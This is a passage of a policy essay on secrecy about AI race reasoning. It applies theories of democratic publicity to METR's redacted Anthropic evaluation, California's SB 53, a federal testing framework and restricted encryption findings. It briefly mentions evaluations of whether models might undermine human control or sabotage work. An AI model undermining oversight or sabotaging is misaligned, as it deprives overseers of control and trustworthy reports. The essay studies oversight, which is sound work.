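The motive for racing should be public because citizens need to know it and the rival has usually guessed it. There could be exceptions. A president who had always denied racing would reveal a good deal by admitting it, but the denial has already deprived the public of its say, so the damage from admitting the truth would partly result from the earlier concealment. A leader whose true motive was permanent dominance would frighten any rival by explaining it, but that fear would be justified, which by Luban's standard counts against the plan.

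Conditions for stopping should also be public, because a rival can use them to judge what its own restraint would achieve. If they were secret, they would be nearly useless, because nobody could act to meet them.

Secrecy is easiest to justify for timetables, because a rival that knows when a training run will begin can try to beat the date, while most citizens can judge the policy without knowing it. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, stopping is safer when the rival can see it. A government that hid its pauses would lose that benefit without gaining any security, so it should end the secrecy as soon as the work stops.

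The estimate is the weakest part of the arrangement. A leader who says a rival is right behind but classifies the proof is asking for the same trust that the American government asked for before the Iraq war. The table therefore includes independent reviewers, who would read the whole estimate and say publicly whether it supports the policy. Citizens would still have to trust the reviewers, but the reviewers wouldn't be the people who wanted to race.

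### Review after the race

Thompson's third condition lets citizens review the details once officials have acted. This is a check on most policies, because voters can remove the officials and reverse the policy. But according to race reasoning, whoever wins an AI race may stay ahead forever, and the usual argument against racing is that a hurried system could cause a catastrophe. If either is right, voters may be able to reverse little by the time they review the decision.

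Existing schedules for releasing secrets are also much too slow for a field where rivals can catch up within months. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018), an article by Dorota Mokrosinska, mentions that Poland reviews its classified documents every five years and that Dutch law sets periods of 25, 50 and 75 years. A release schedule for AI would have to be tied to the pace of the work, perhaps releasing each estimate a year after the training run it was used to justify.

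Later release can still improve decisions before anyone reads the files. Luban argues that the best way to get officials to make policies that could survive publicity is to make it more likely that those policies will become public. An analyst who expects experts to read her estimate in a year has a reason not to exaggerate how close the rival is. The prospect of later release has less effect on a leader who expects to have won the race or left office by then.

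So more of the checking has to happen before the decision. Pozen's second strategy is to divide disclosure, so that members of Congress receive sensitive information that the public doesn't. American law already does this for covert action. A president can limit notice of an operation to eight congressional leaders after deciding that extraordinary circumstances require it. A similar group could hear the full case for shortening a safety test in time to object.

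### Leaks from the debate itself

Sagar has two objections to Thompson's rule. First, explaining why something must stay secret can reveal part of the secret. Second, the officials who want the secrecy are in practice the ones who decide how much harm an explanation would do. He says that asking them to calculate the harm is "like asking the suspect to provide the evidence".

His main evidence is the budget of the American intelligence agencies. For decades officials refused to publish even the total. William Colby, a former head of the CIA, told Congress that a single figure would start a debate about what it included and why it had changed, which would soon lead to disclosure of the details. When the question went to court, one judge wrote that the law left the decision to the director of central intelligence, so it didn't matter that the person requesting the figure thought it harmless.

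Pozen accepts that small admissions can together expose a secret. In his example, the CIA secretly plans to assassinate a foreign prime minister. If the president announces that the United States will remove the man "by any means necessary", thousands of people can list the likely methods, and some will guess correctly.

An AI rule could reveal secret information in the same way. Suppose a law permits shorter safety tests only when a rival is within six months of catching up, and requires the government to announce each time it uses the exception. The rival would learn from every announcement that the government thinks the gap is less than six months, even if the estimate were officially secret, and this kind of news makes competitors hurry.

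A legislature could reduce the leak by allowing several grounds for shorter tests and not requiring the government to say which one applied. If only four in ten uses rested on a close rival, a rival that saw only the announcement would put the chance of some other ground at 60 per cent. The legislature could also ask for yearly totals. American surveillance law works roughly like this, since the public gets statistics about secret court orders while congressional committees receive the important legal rulings. But any information the law withholds from the rival is also withheld from the public, which then learns less about each decision.

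Sagar's first objection is therefore serious for disclosing estimates and timetables, but it has less force against a debate about the motive. When legislators discuss whether rivalry with China justifies taking a risk, China learns only that they are thinking about the rivalry, which it already knew.

Colby's prediction also deserves some suspicion. The American government has published the total intelligence budget every year since 2007, and the agencies have kept most of their programmes secret. Officials have good reason to overstate the harm of disclosure when asked to estimate it, which supports Sagar's second objection but weakens his first.

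The natural reply to the second objection is to have someone else judge the harm. Pozen thinks the variety of people who share a secret matters more than the number. If a few Justice Department lawyers learned of the assassination plot, their job would be to ask whether it was legal, and they might get it cancelled. For AI, a review group made up only of intelligence officers would tend to ask how to stay ahead. Adding a safety researcher and an arms control negotiator would probably change the discussion more than another ten intelligence officers would.

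Such groups have well-known weaknesses. Members of the governing party may not want to embarrass a minister, and the executive can choose which documents to hand over. Mokrosinska reports some remedies. In Germany, the majority and the opposition take turns chairing the committee that oversees the intelligence services. A proposed remedy would let a small group vote to pass information to a larger one, so that officials couldn't count on a friendly committee to keep it secret.

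These remedies weaken Sagar's second objection but don't fully answer it. He concludes that democracies in practice depend on leaks, and therefore on the courage of leakers, to expose abuses of secrecy. If a government lied to its reviewers about how close a rival was, a leak might well be the only way to catch it.

### Thompson's missing foundation

Thompson claims that some of the best reasons for secrecy rest on the same democratic values that count against it. Mokrosinska replies in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* that he doesn't show this. Thompson defends openness because officials must be accountable, but he defends secrecy on other grounds: that it is sometimes necessary, and that it is acceptable when second-order publicity accompanies it.

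She suggests that he may be relying on hypothetical consent, the idea that citizens would agree to a secret policy if they had the chance. That would be a poor basis for hiding race reasoning, because an official who assumes the public would consent to racing may be wrong, as the Change Research poll suggests. The deeper the secret, the harder this assumption is to check, because the official can't ask many people without giving the secret away.

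Mokrosinska instead argues from the nature of political authority, which she calls "content-independent" because people have a duty to follow a law made by a legitimate body whether or not they agree with what it requires. Citizens therefore authorize a set of procedures and limits, and they don't have to know each policy that officials make within them, so officials may sometimes hide the details. She requires that the policies stay within the limits citizens have set and that there be some way to hold officials to account. Deep secrets have no authority on this view, because nobody can obey an order not to look for something when the order itself is secret.

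This seems to allow more than Thompson does. If citizens can authorize policies without knowing what those policies are, why should they need to know the reasons for them?

One answer is that citizens often limit the reasons officials may act on. A law might let officials shorten a safety test to meet a foreign threat but not to help a favoured company win customers. The action is the same in both cases, so only someone who knows the reason can tell whether the official has broken the law. A committee could check a single decision in private. But citizens need to know that officials treat foreign threats as a reason before they can decide whether to allow it.

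Another gap is that Mokrosinska's argument explains why people should follow rules they didn't choose, whereas an AI race mostly exposes them to danger rather than requiring them to obey. A duty to follow properly made laws does not obviously include a duty to bear a risk for reasons the government won't reveal.

### Whether authorization is itself a signal

A parliament that debates whether to hide its AI timetables suggests to a rival that they are worth hiding. The rival may conclude that a race is under way, much as Flyorov did when papers on fission stopped appearing. Second-order publicity would then cause the alarm that secrecy was supposed to prevent.

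Once a known rule is in place, a rival cannot infer from a country's silence whether it is racing, as the worked example with countries A and B showed. But the decision to adopt the rule could itself alarm a rival, because countries that plan to race may be keener on it. B thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that A will race, and holds back as long as the chance is no more than a third. If 60 per cent of racers and 40 per cent of other countries would pass a secrecy law, then out of 1,000 countries like A, 150 racers and 300 others would pass it. The chance that a country with such a law is a racer would be 150/450, or a third. So B keeps holding back if racers are at most one and a half times as likely as others to pass the law.

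Peaceful countries therefore need good reasons of their own to pass the law. Even a country with no wish to race wants to prevent the theft of its models and avoid exposing its spies. If it passes a law covering those things during a quiet period, other countries can infer little about its plans, whereas they could infer a great deal from a law rushed through in a crisis and limited to "the race with China". This division also keeps the motive and the conditions for stopping public, so a country can pass the law and repeat its offer to stop on the same day.

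### Companies without voters

The public does not elect the leaders of the companies that train the most advanced models. If a chief executive decides to keep the company's reasoning about the race secret, the public cannot authorize the secrecy at Time One or review it at Time Three. Shareholders can vote, but they benefit financially if the company wins, and most of the people at risk are not shareholders.

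A company might answer that it needs no authorization because its reasoning is private. Mokrosinska (2018), in *Why states have no right to privacy*, concedes that organized groups, including companies, can have a right to privacy, but argues that nobody can claim it against the people to whom they are accountable. A stockbroker who ruins a client can't refuse to explain what she did with the client's money by calling it her own business. Governments are likewise accountable to their citizens, so they have no right to privacy against them.

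The comparison doesn't fit AI companies perfectly, because the public never hired them. But their claim to privacy is weaker than it may seem. On the account Mokrosinska uses, private matters are those beyond the legitimate concern of others. A company's salaries and most of its designs could qualify, but its reason for exposing outsiders to a serious danger could not, because it is a legitimate concern of those outsiders.

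If privacy can't justify the company's concealment, it has to rely on secrecy, and Mokrosinska argues that a right to secrecy comes from other people's consent. Her example is someone who asks a friend to keep the plans for a surprise party from her. The friend then has a right to hide them, and she has a duty not to look. No individual can consent on behalf of everyone whom an AI model might harm, but a legislature can come closer to doing so than a board of directors. It could pass a law that lets companies hide designs and dates but requires them to publish their reasons for weakening a safeguard and to send their estimates of competitors to a regulator. In *Democracy Beyond Disclosure*, a dissertation that Thompson supervised, Bruno (2017) similarly argues that duties of transparency bind private actors as well as public ones, and that both may sometimes act behind closed doors.

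Until a legislature acts, a company can publish its own rule about what it keeps secret. That would satisfy the second of Thompson's conditions, because people would know that the company was hiding things, but not the third, because they would have no way to refuse.

Even a good law would leave out people in other countries, who share the danger but have no vote. Pozen notes that a government usually owes less information to foreigners than to its own citizens, even when its actions affect foreigners more. Two governments could agree by treaty on what each must tell the other's people, but no such treaty exists. For now, people abroad learn a government's reasons for racing only if a leader states them in public, where the rival government will hear them too.

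## AI secrecy arrangements measured against second-order publicity

Thompson's rule allows secrecy about details if citizens know about the secrecy, can approve or reject it in advance and can review the details afterwards. Four recent arrangements can be measured against that rule: an outside evaluation of Anthropic, a California law, a federal scheme for testing models and a set of restricted findings about encryption. The questions for each are whether the public knows about the secrecy, whether anyone has explained it, who authorized it, whether anyone independent sees the hidden material and whether anyone will review it later.

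### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. The METR staff held about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

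Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Its stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". No other public case more closely matches the argument that candour would intensify the race.

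METR had kept the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of what it had seen but could not discuss, which included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. So readers know roughly what is missing. But METR warns that some redactions are hard to describe clearly without revealing what they hide, which is Sagar's first objection to second-order publicity.

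The redactions seem better suited to preventing copying than to preventing alarm. Anthropic let METR publish the finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed, which is the news most likely to make a competitor hurry. Estimates of algorithmic progress could help a competitor differently, by showing its engineers which lines of research are productive. The case for silence about race reasoning depends on the risk of alarming competitors, so even this example supports it only partly.

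The redactions were a loss to the public because the hidden evidence was ambiguous. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure what to make of it. Another expert might have interpreted it differently. The published numbers are also open to disagreement. METR's main estimate from benchmark scores is that progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal.

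Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had worried about this kind of trust a few weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra pointed out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardized claims about risk that an auditor could check. An accountant who inspects private books can apply well-known rules, but an AI evaluator with private access has to make a judgement call. Other researchers can't help improve the evaluator's method if they never see the evidence.

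The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if the report could not have come out otherwise. An earlier review gives his position some support. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR and dated 20 October, assessed a different part of the company's safety case. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, yet it redacted nothing. But the reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report, so they had far less to reveal. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of a company's openness, since a company can keep it at zero by showing reviewers very little.

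### What an outside reader caught

METR's access also revealed that Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. The company's public risk report in August acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

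The public sentence omitted an important doubt, though it was not exactly false. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but judges it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Nobody outside the company could have found the omission without the private text. This is good evidence for Pozen's recommendation to let independent people read what the public can't.

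METR's independence has limits, most of which it disclosed itself. It took no payment but used free computing credits from Anthropic. One team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the talks between the two organizations, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism.

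Anthropic also controlled which questions METR could investigate. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. That division would have been useful evidence of how hard the company was racing. METR could still tell the public that the check had been dropped, but it had no conclusion to report.

The two organizations settled these terms between themselves. Such terms vary by project, but no voter or legislature agreed to them in this case or in the two that follow. In 2025 Anthropic had shown METR full and redacted drafts of a report on sabotage by AI models, which METR assessed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For a later study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR wrote each company a private report and let the company approve which non-public evidence would be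 published.

### A request to read the report in confidence

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, tested Anthropic's reason for the redactions by asking the company for the full report. Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*, reports that Byrne gave the company the alternative of justifying each redaction.

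Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White (2026) wrote in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. The letter did not address the redactions individually.

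Of White's two grounds, commercial sensitivity concerns Anthropic's income, while the danger of accelerating other developers concerns everyone who would suffer from a faster race. The same redaction can serve both purposes, so readers can't tell from the published report which mattered more to the company.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter also titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that reasons for not publishing commercial information don't justify withholding it from a committee that would see it in private. Members of Parliament don't train AI models, so if Anthropic still refuses, its fear of helping competitors can rest only on the chance that the committee would leak.

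The chance of a leak isn't negligible, because politicians and their staff talk to journalists, and one careless person could make the estimates permanently public. Anthropic could reduce the risk by letting a few members read the report in a secure room, or by letting METR brief them on the withheld evidence and answer questions. A company that refused every such option would look more concerned about its income or its critics than about the race.

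The committee also speaks for people abroad, whom American secrecy rules usually leave out, but it has little power over an American company. Mowshowitz backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, because the company would find the same request much harder to refuse if it came from Congress.

### California's redaction rules

California's SB 53 includes rules for redaction. Governor Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025 (Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53*, 2025), and it became chapter 138 of that year's statutes (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). Its main duties took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, post a report before releasing a new frontier model, and send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The framework must also cover risks from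 models that a company uses only internally (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*).

*California SB 53* (2025) lets a developer redact these published documents only where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it in the published version, as far as the reason for redacting allows. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years.

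The law comes closer to Thompson's rule than METR's agreement does, because elected representatives debated the permitted grounds for secrecy in public and can change them. It would not have restrained Anthropic in METR's case, since it applies to documents that developers publish to comply with it, and METR's report was voluntary. Even if it had applied, Anthropic's reason might well have been acceptable, because information that would help competitors can often count as a trade secret.

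The law is weakest on independent checking. The developer decides whether a redaction is necessary, and no official routinely reads the redacted passages. Developers must keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator could examine it later, but the law sets no date for publishing it. The law firm ZwillGen warns developers against redacting so much that their disclosures stop being useful, and notes that misleading statements can now lead to civil liability. The threat of liability may restrain companies more than the duty to justify redactions does.

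Officials learn more after something goes wrong. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) explains that the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may share these reports with legislators, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security.

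Another provision comes close to requiring candid disclosure. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company that weakened a safeguard because a competitor was catching up, but publicly gave a different reason, could be breaking the law. Anthropic's explanation for withdrawing its unilateral safety commitment, that the least careful developers would otherwise set the pace, is the kind of justification this provision requires.

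A company might argue for redacting such a justification on the grounds that explaining its race reasoning would make competitors speed up and so endanger public safety. But it would then have to describe the redaction and say why it was necessary. Saying that it removed its reasoning because competitors might hurry would tell them most of what it wanted to hide. A company can admit to hiding a date or a technical method and still keep it secret, but this mostly doesn't work for a race motive.

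### The federal testing framework

Trump's June 2026 executive order called for voluntary government testing of leading models before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its best models. An October analysis in Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration would not disclose how the framework worked. The framework is therefore not a deep secret, because the public knows that it exists and that officials are withholding information about it, but the public has little else to judge.

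Unmarked police cars are acceptable partly because drivers know the speed limit. A government that tests AI models has good reasons to hide specific test questions, which a developer could train its model to pass, and the weaknesses the tests find. It has much less reason to hide what kinds of danger would delay a release, who makes the decision and how a company can appeal. These are the policy itself, so Thompson's rule requires the government to make them public.

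The president has a better claim to authorize secrecy than a company's chief executive because voters elected him. But voters can't say whether they approve of a system whose rules they haven't seen. The secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. If the government delays one company's model for three weeks and passes a competitor's in three days, outsiders can't tell whether the first model was more dangerous or the second company had better connections.

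Here too the race motive is public. Trump openly cited America's lead over China when he called off the earlier version of the order, so China has already heard the motive. The procedure is still hidden, so American voters don't know the rules.

### The restricted encryption findings

On 2 December 2026 three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that American companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use, but said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice that day, the NSA warned of "a significant threat" to the encryption that protects sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two accounts. Doing so would have required access to the findings.

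Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies told the government promptly and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or the exact timing of the discoveries. They also urged everyone to move to newer, post-quantum encryption, which does not share the weaknesses, and brought forward their own move to the first half of 2027. In *The world is not ending*, Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) describe the companies and the government coordinating their statements to calm fears after a week of conflicting warnings.

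This secrecy is the best justified of the four. An attacker who knew the method could use it against systems that nobody has yet repaired, while most people can protect themselves by following the advice to switch, without knowing the method. Anthropic has published other attacks when they were less dangerous. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes improved attacks on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use.

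The warning still gave cryptographers a fairly good idea of where to look for the weakness. The companies wrote that the post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics from the methods they replace, which rely mainly on factoring large numbers and on a related problem called the discrete logarithm. The warning also let other laboratories know that AI can find such weaknesses, and OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem suggests how quickly a rumour of success can redirect a laboratory. But the companies could not have urged everybody to replace their encryption without revealing that something was wrong with it.

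No legislature authorized the arrangement. The officials who read the findings are independent of the companies, but the NSA also breaks foreign codes, so it may benefit if some weaknesses stay secret longer than public safety requires. An outside panel of cryptographers with no role in espionage would be a better check. The companies gave no date for publishing the details. A natural time would be once the important systems have switched to new encryption, because most of the reason for secrecy will then be gone.

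The joint statement also contains a mild form of race reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI defended continuing this research by arguing that American laboratories are not the only ones doing it and that slowing down would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They published this argument alongside their announcement that they would keep the findings secret.

### Outside reviewers need insiders who can talk

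An evaluator can read only the documents it knows to ask for. Employees can tell it that a better dataset exists, or that a reassuring chart leaves out the worst results. That is why METR's interviews at Anthropic were valuable. A dispute at OpenAI shows how easily such help can be lost.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both accounts that month in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how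 he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job.

Both sides could be partly right. Someone can break a rule about confidential files while honestly informing an evaluator, especially if the rule is vague about what evaluators may see. Outsiders would need the policy, the messages and the investigation's findings to decide who has the better case, but much of that material is likely to be confidential.

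The three fired employees wrote that they feared OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Employees who can't tell which remarks to an evaluator might end their careers will probably say less, even if OpenAI had good grounds for firing the three. Less than a month earlier, Altman had promised to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access for outside evaluators. That access is much less useful if employees are afraid to explain what the evaluators are looking at.

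California's law helps only a little. It requires large developers to give employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic risks, and it protects certain safety staff who take serious concerns to the attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people within the company. It does not list private evaluators such as METR. A company could fill the gap by agreeing with the evaluator, before work starts, on what employees may tell it, and by letting the evaluator report publicly if the company punishes an employee for speaking to the evaluator.

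### Evidence and methods, but rarely motives

The table compares the four arrangements.

| | METR's report | SB 53 | Federal framework | Encryption findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Does the public know of the secrecy?** | Yes, with a list of missing evidence | Yes, developers must describe redactions | Yes, in outline | Yes |
| **Are the grounds public?** | Yes: commercial harm and helping competitors | Yes, from a fixed list | Unclear | Yes: preventing attacks |
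| **Who authorized it?** | Anthropic and METR | An elected legislature | The president | The companies, in consultation with officials |
| **Who independent sees the hidden material?** | METR | Nobody routinely | Unclear | Government agencies |
| **When is the later review?** | No date | No date, but developers keep the text for five years | Unclear | No date |

All four arrangements satisfy Thompson's demand that people know about the secrecy. Only California's law gave elected legislators a vote on the grounds for secrecy, but it lacks the independent reader who made METR's work useful. None of the four sets a date for releasing the withheld material, although releasing it a year or two later would often do little harm because AI methods age so quickly.

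The arrangements mostly hide evidence, methods and procedures. Anthropic redacted its estimates of algorithmic progress while its chief executive published essays on why the company would not simply stop. The encryption statement concealed the mathematics but explained why the research would continue. In each case, people protected dangerous or valuable information without hiding their reasons for racing. These arrangements therefore aren't a precedent for keeping those reasons secret too, though the table would not include a company or government that had successfully hidden its motive.
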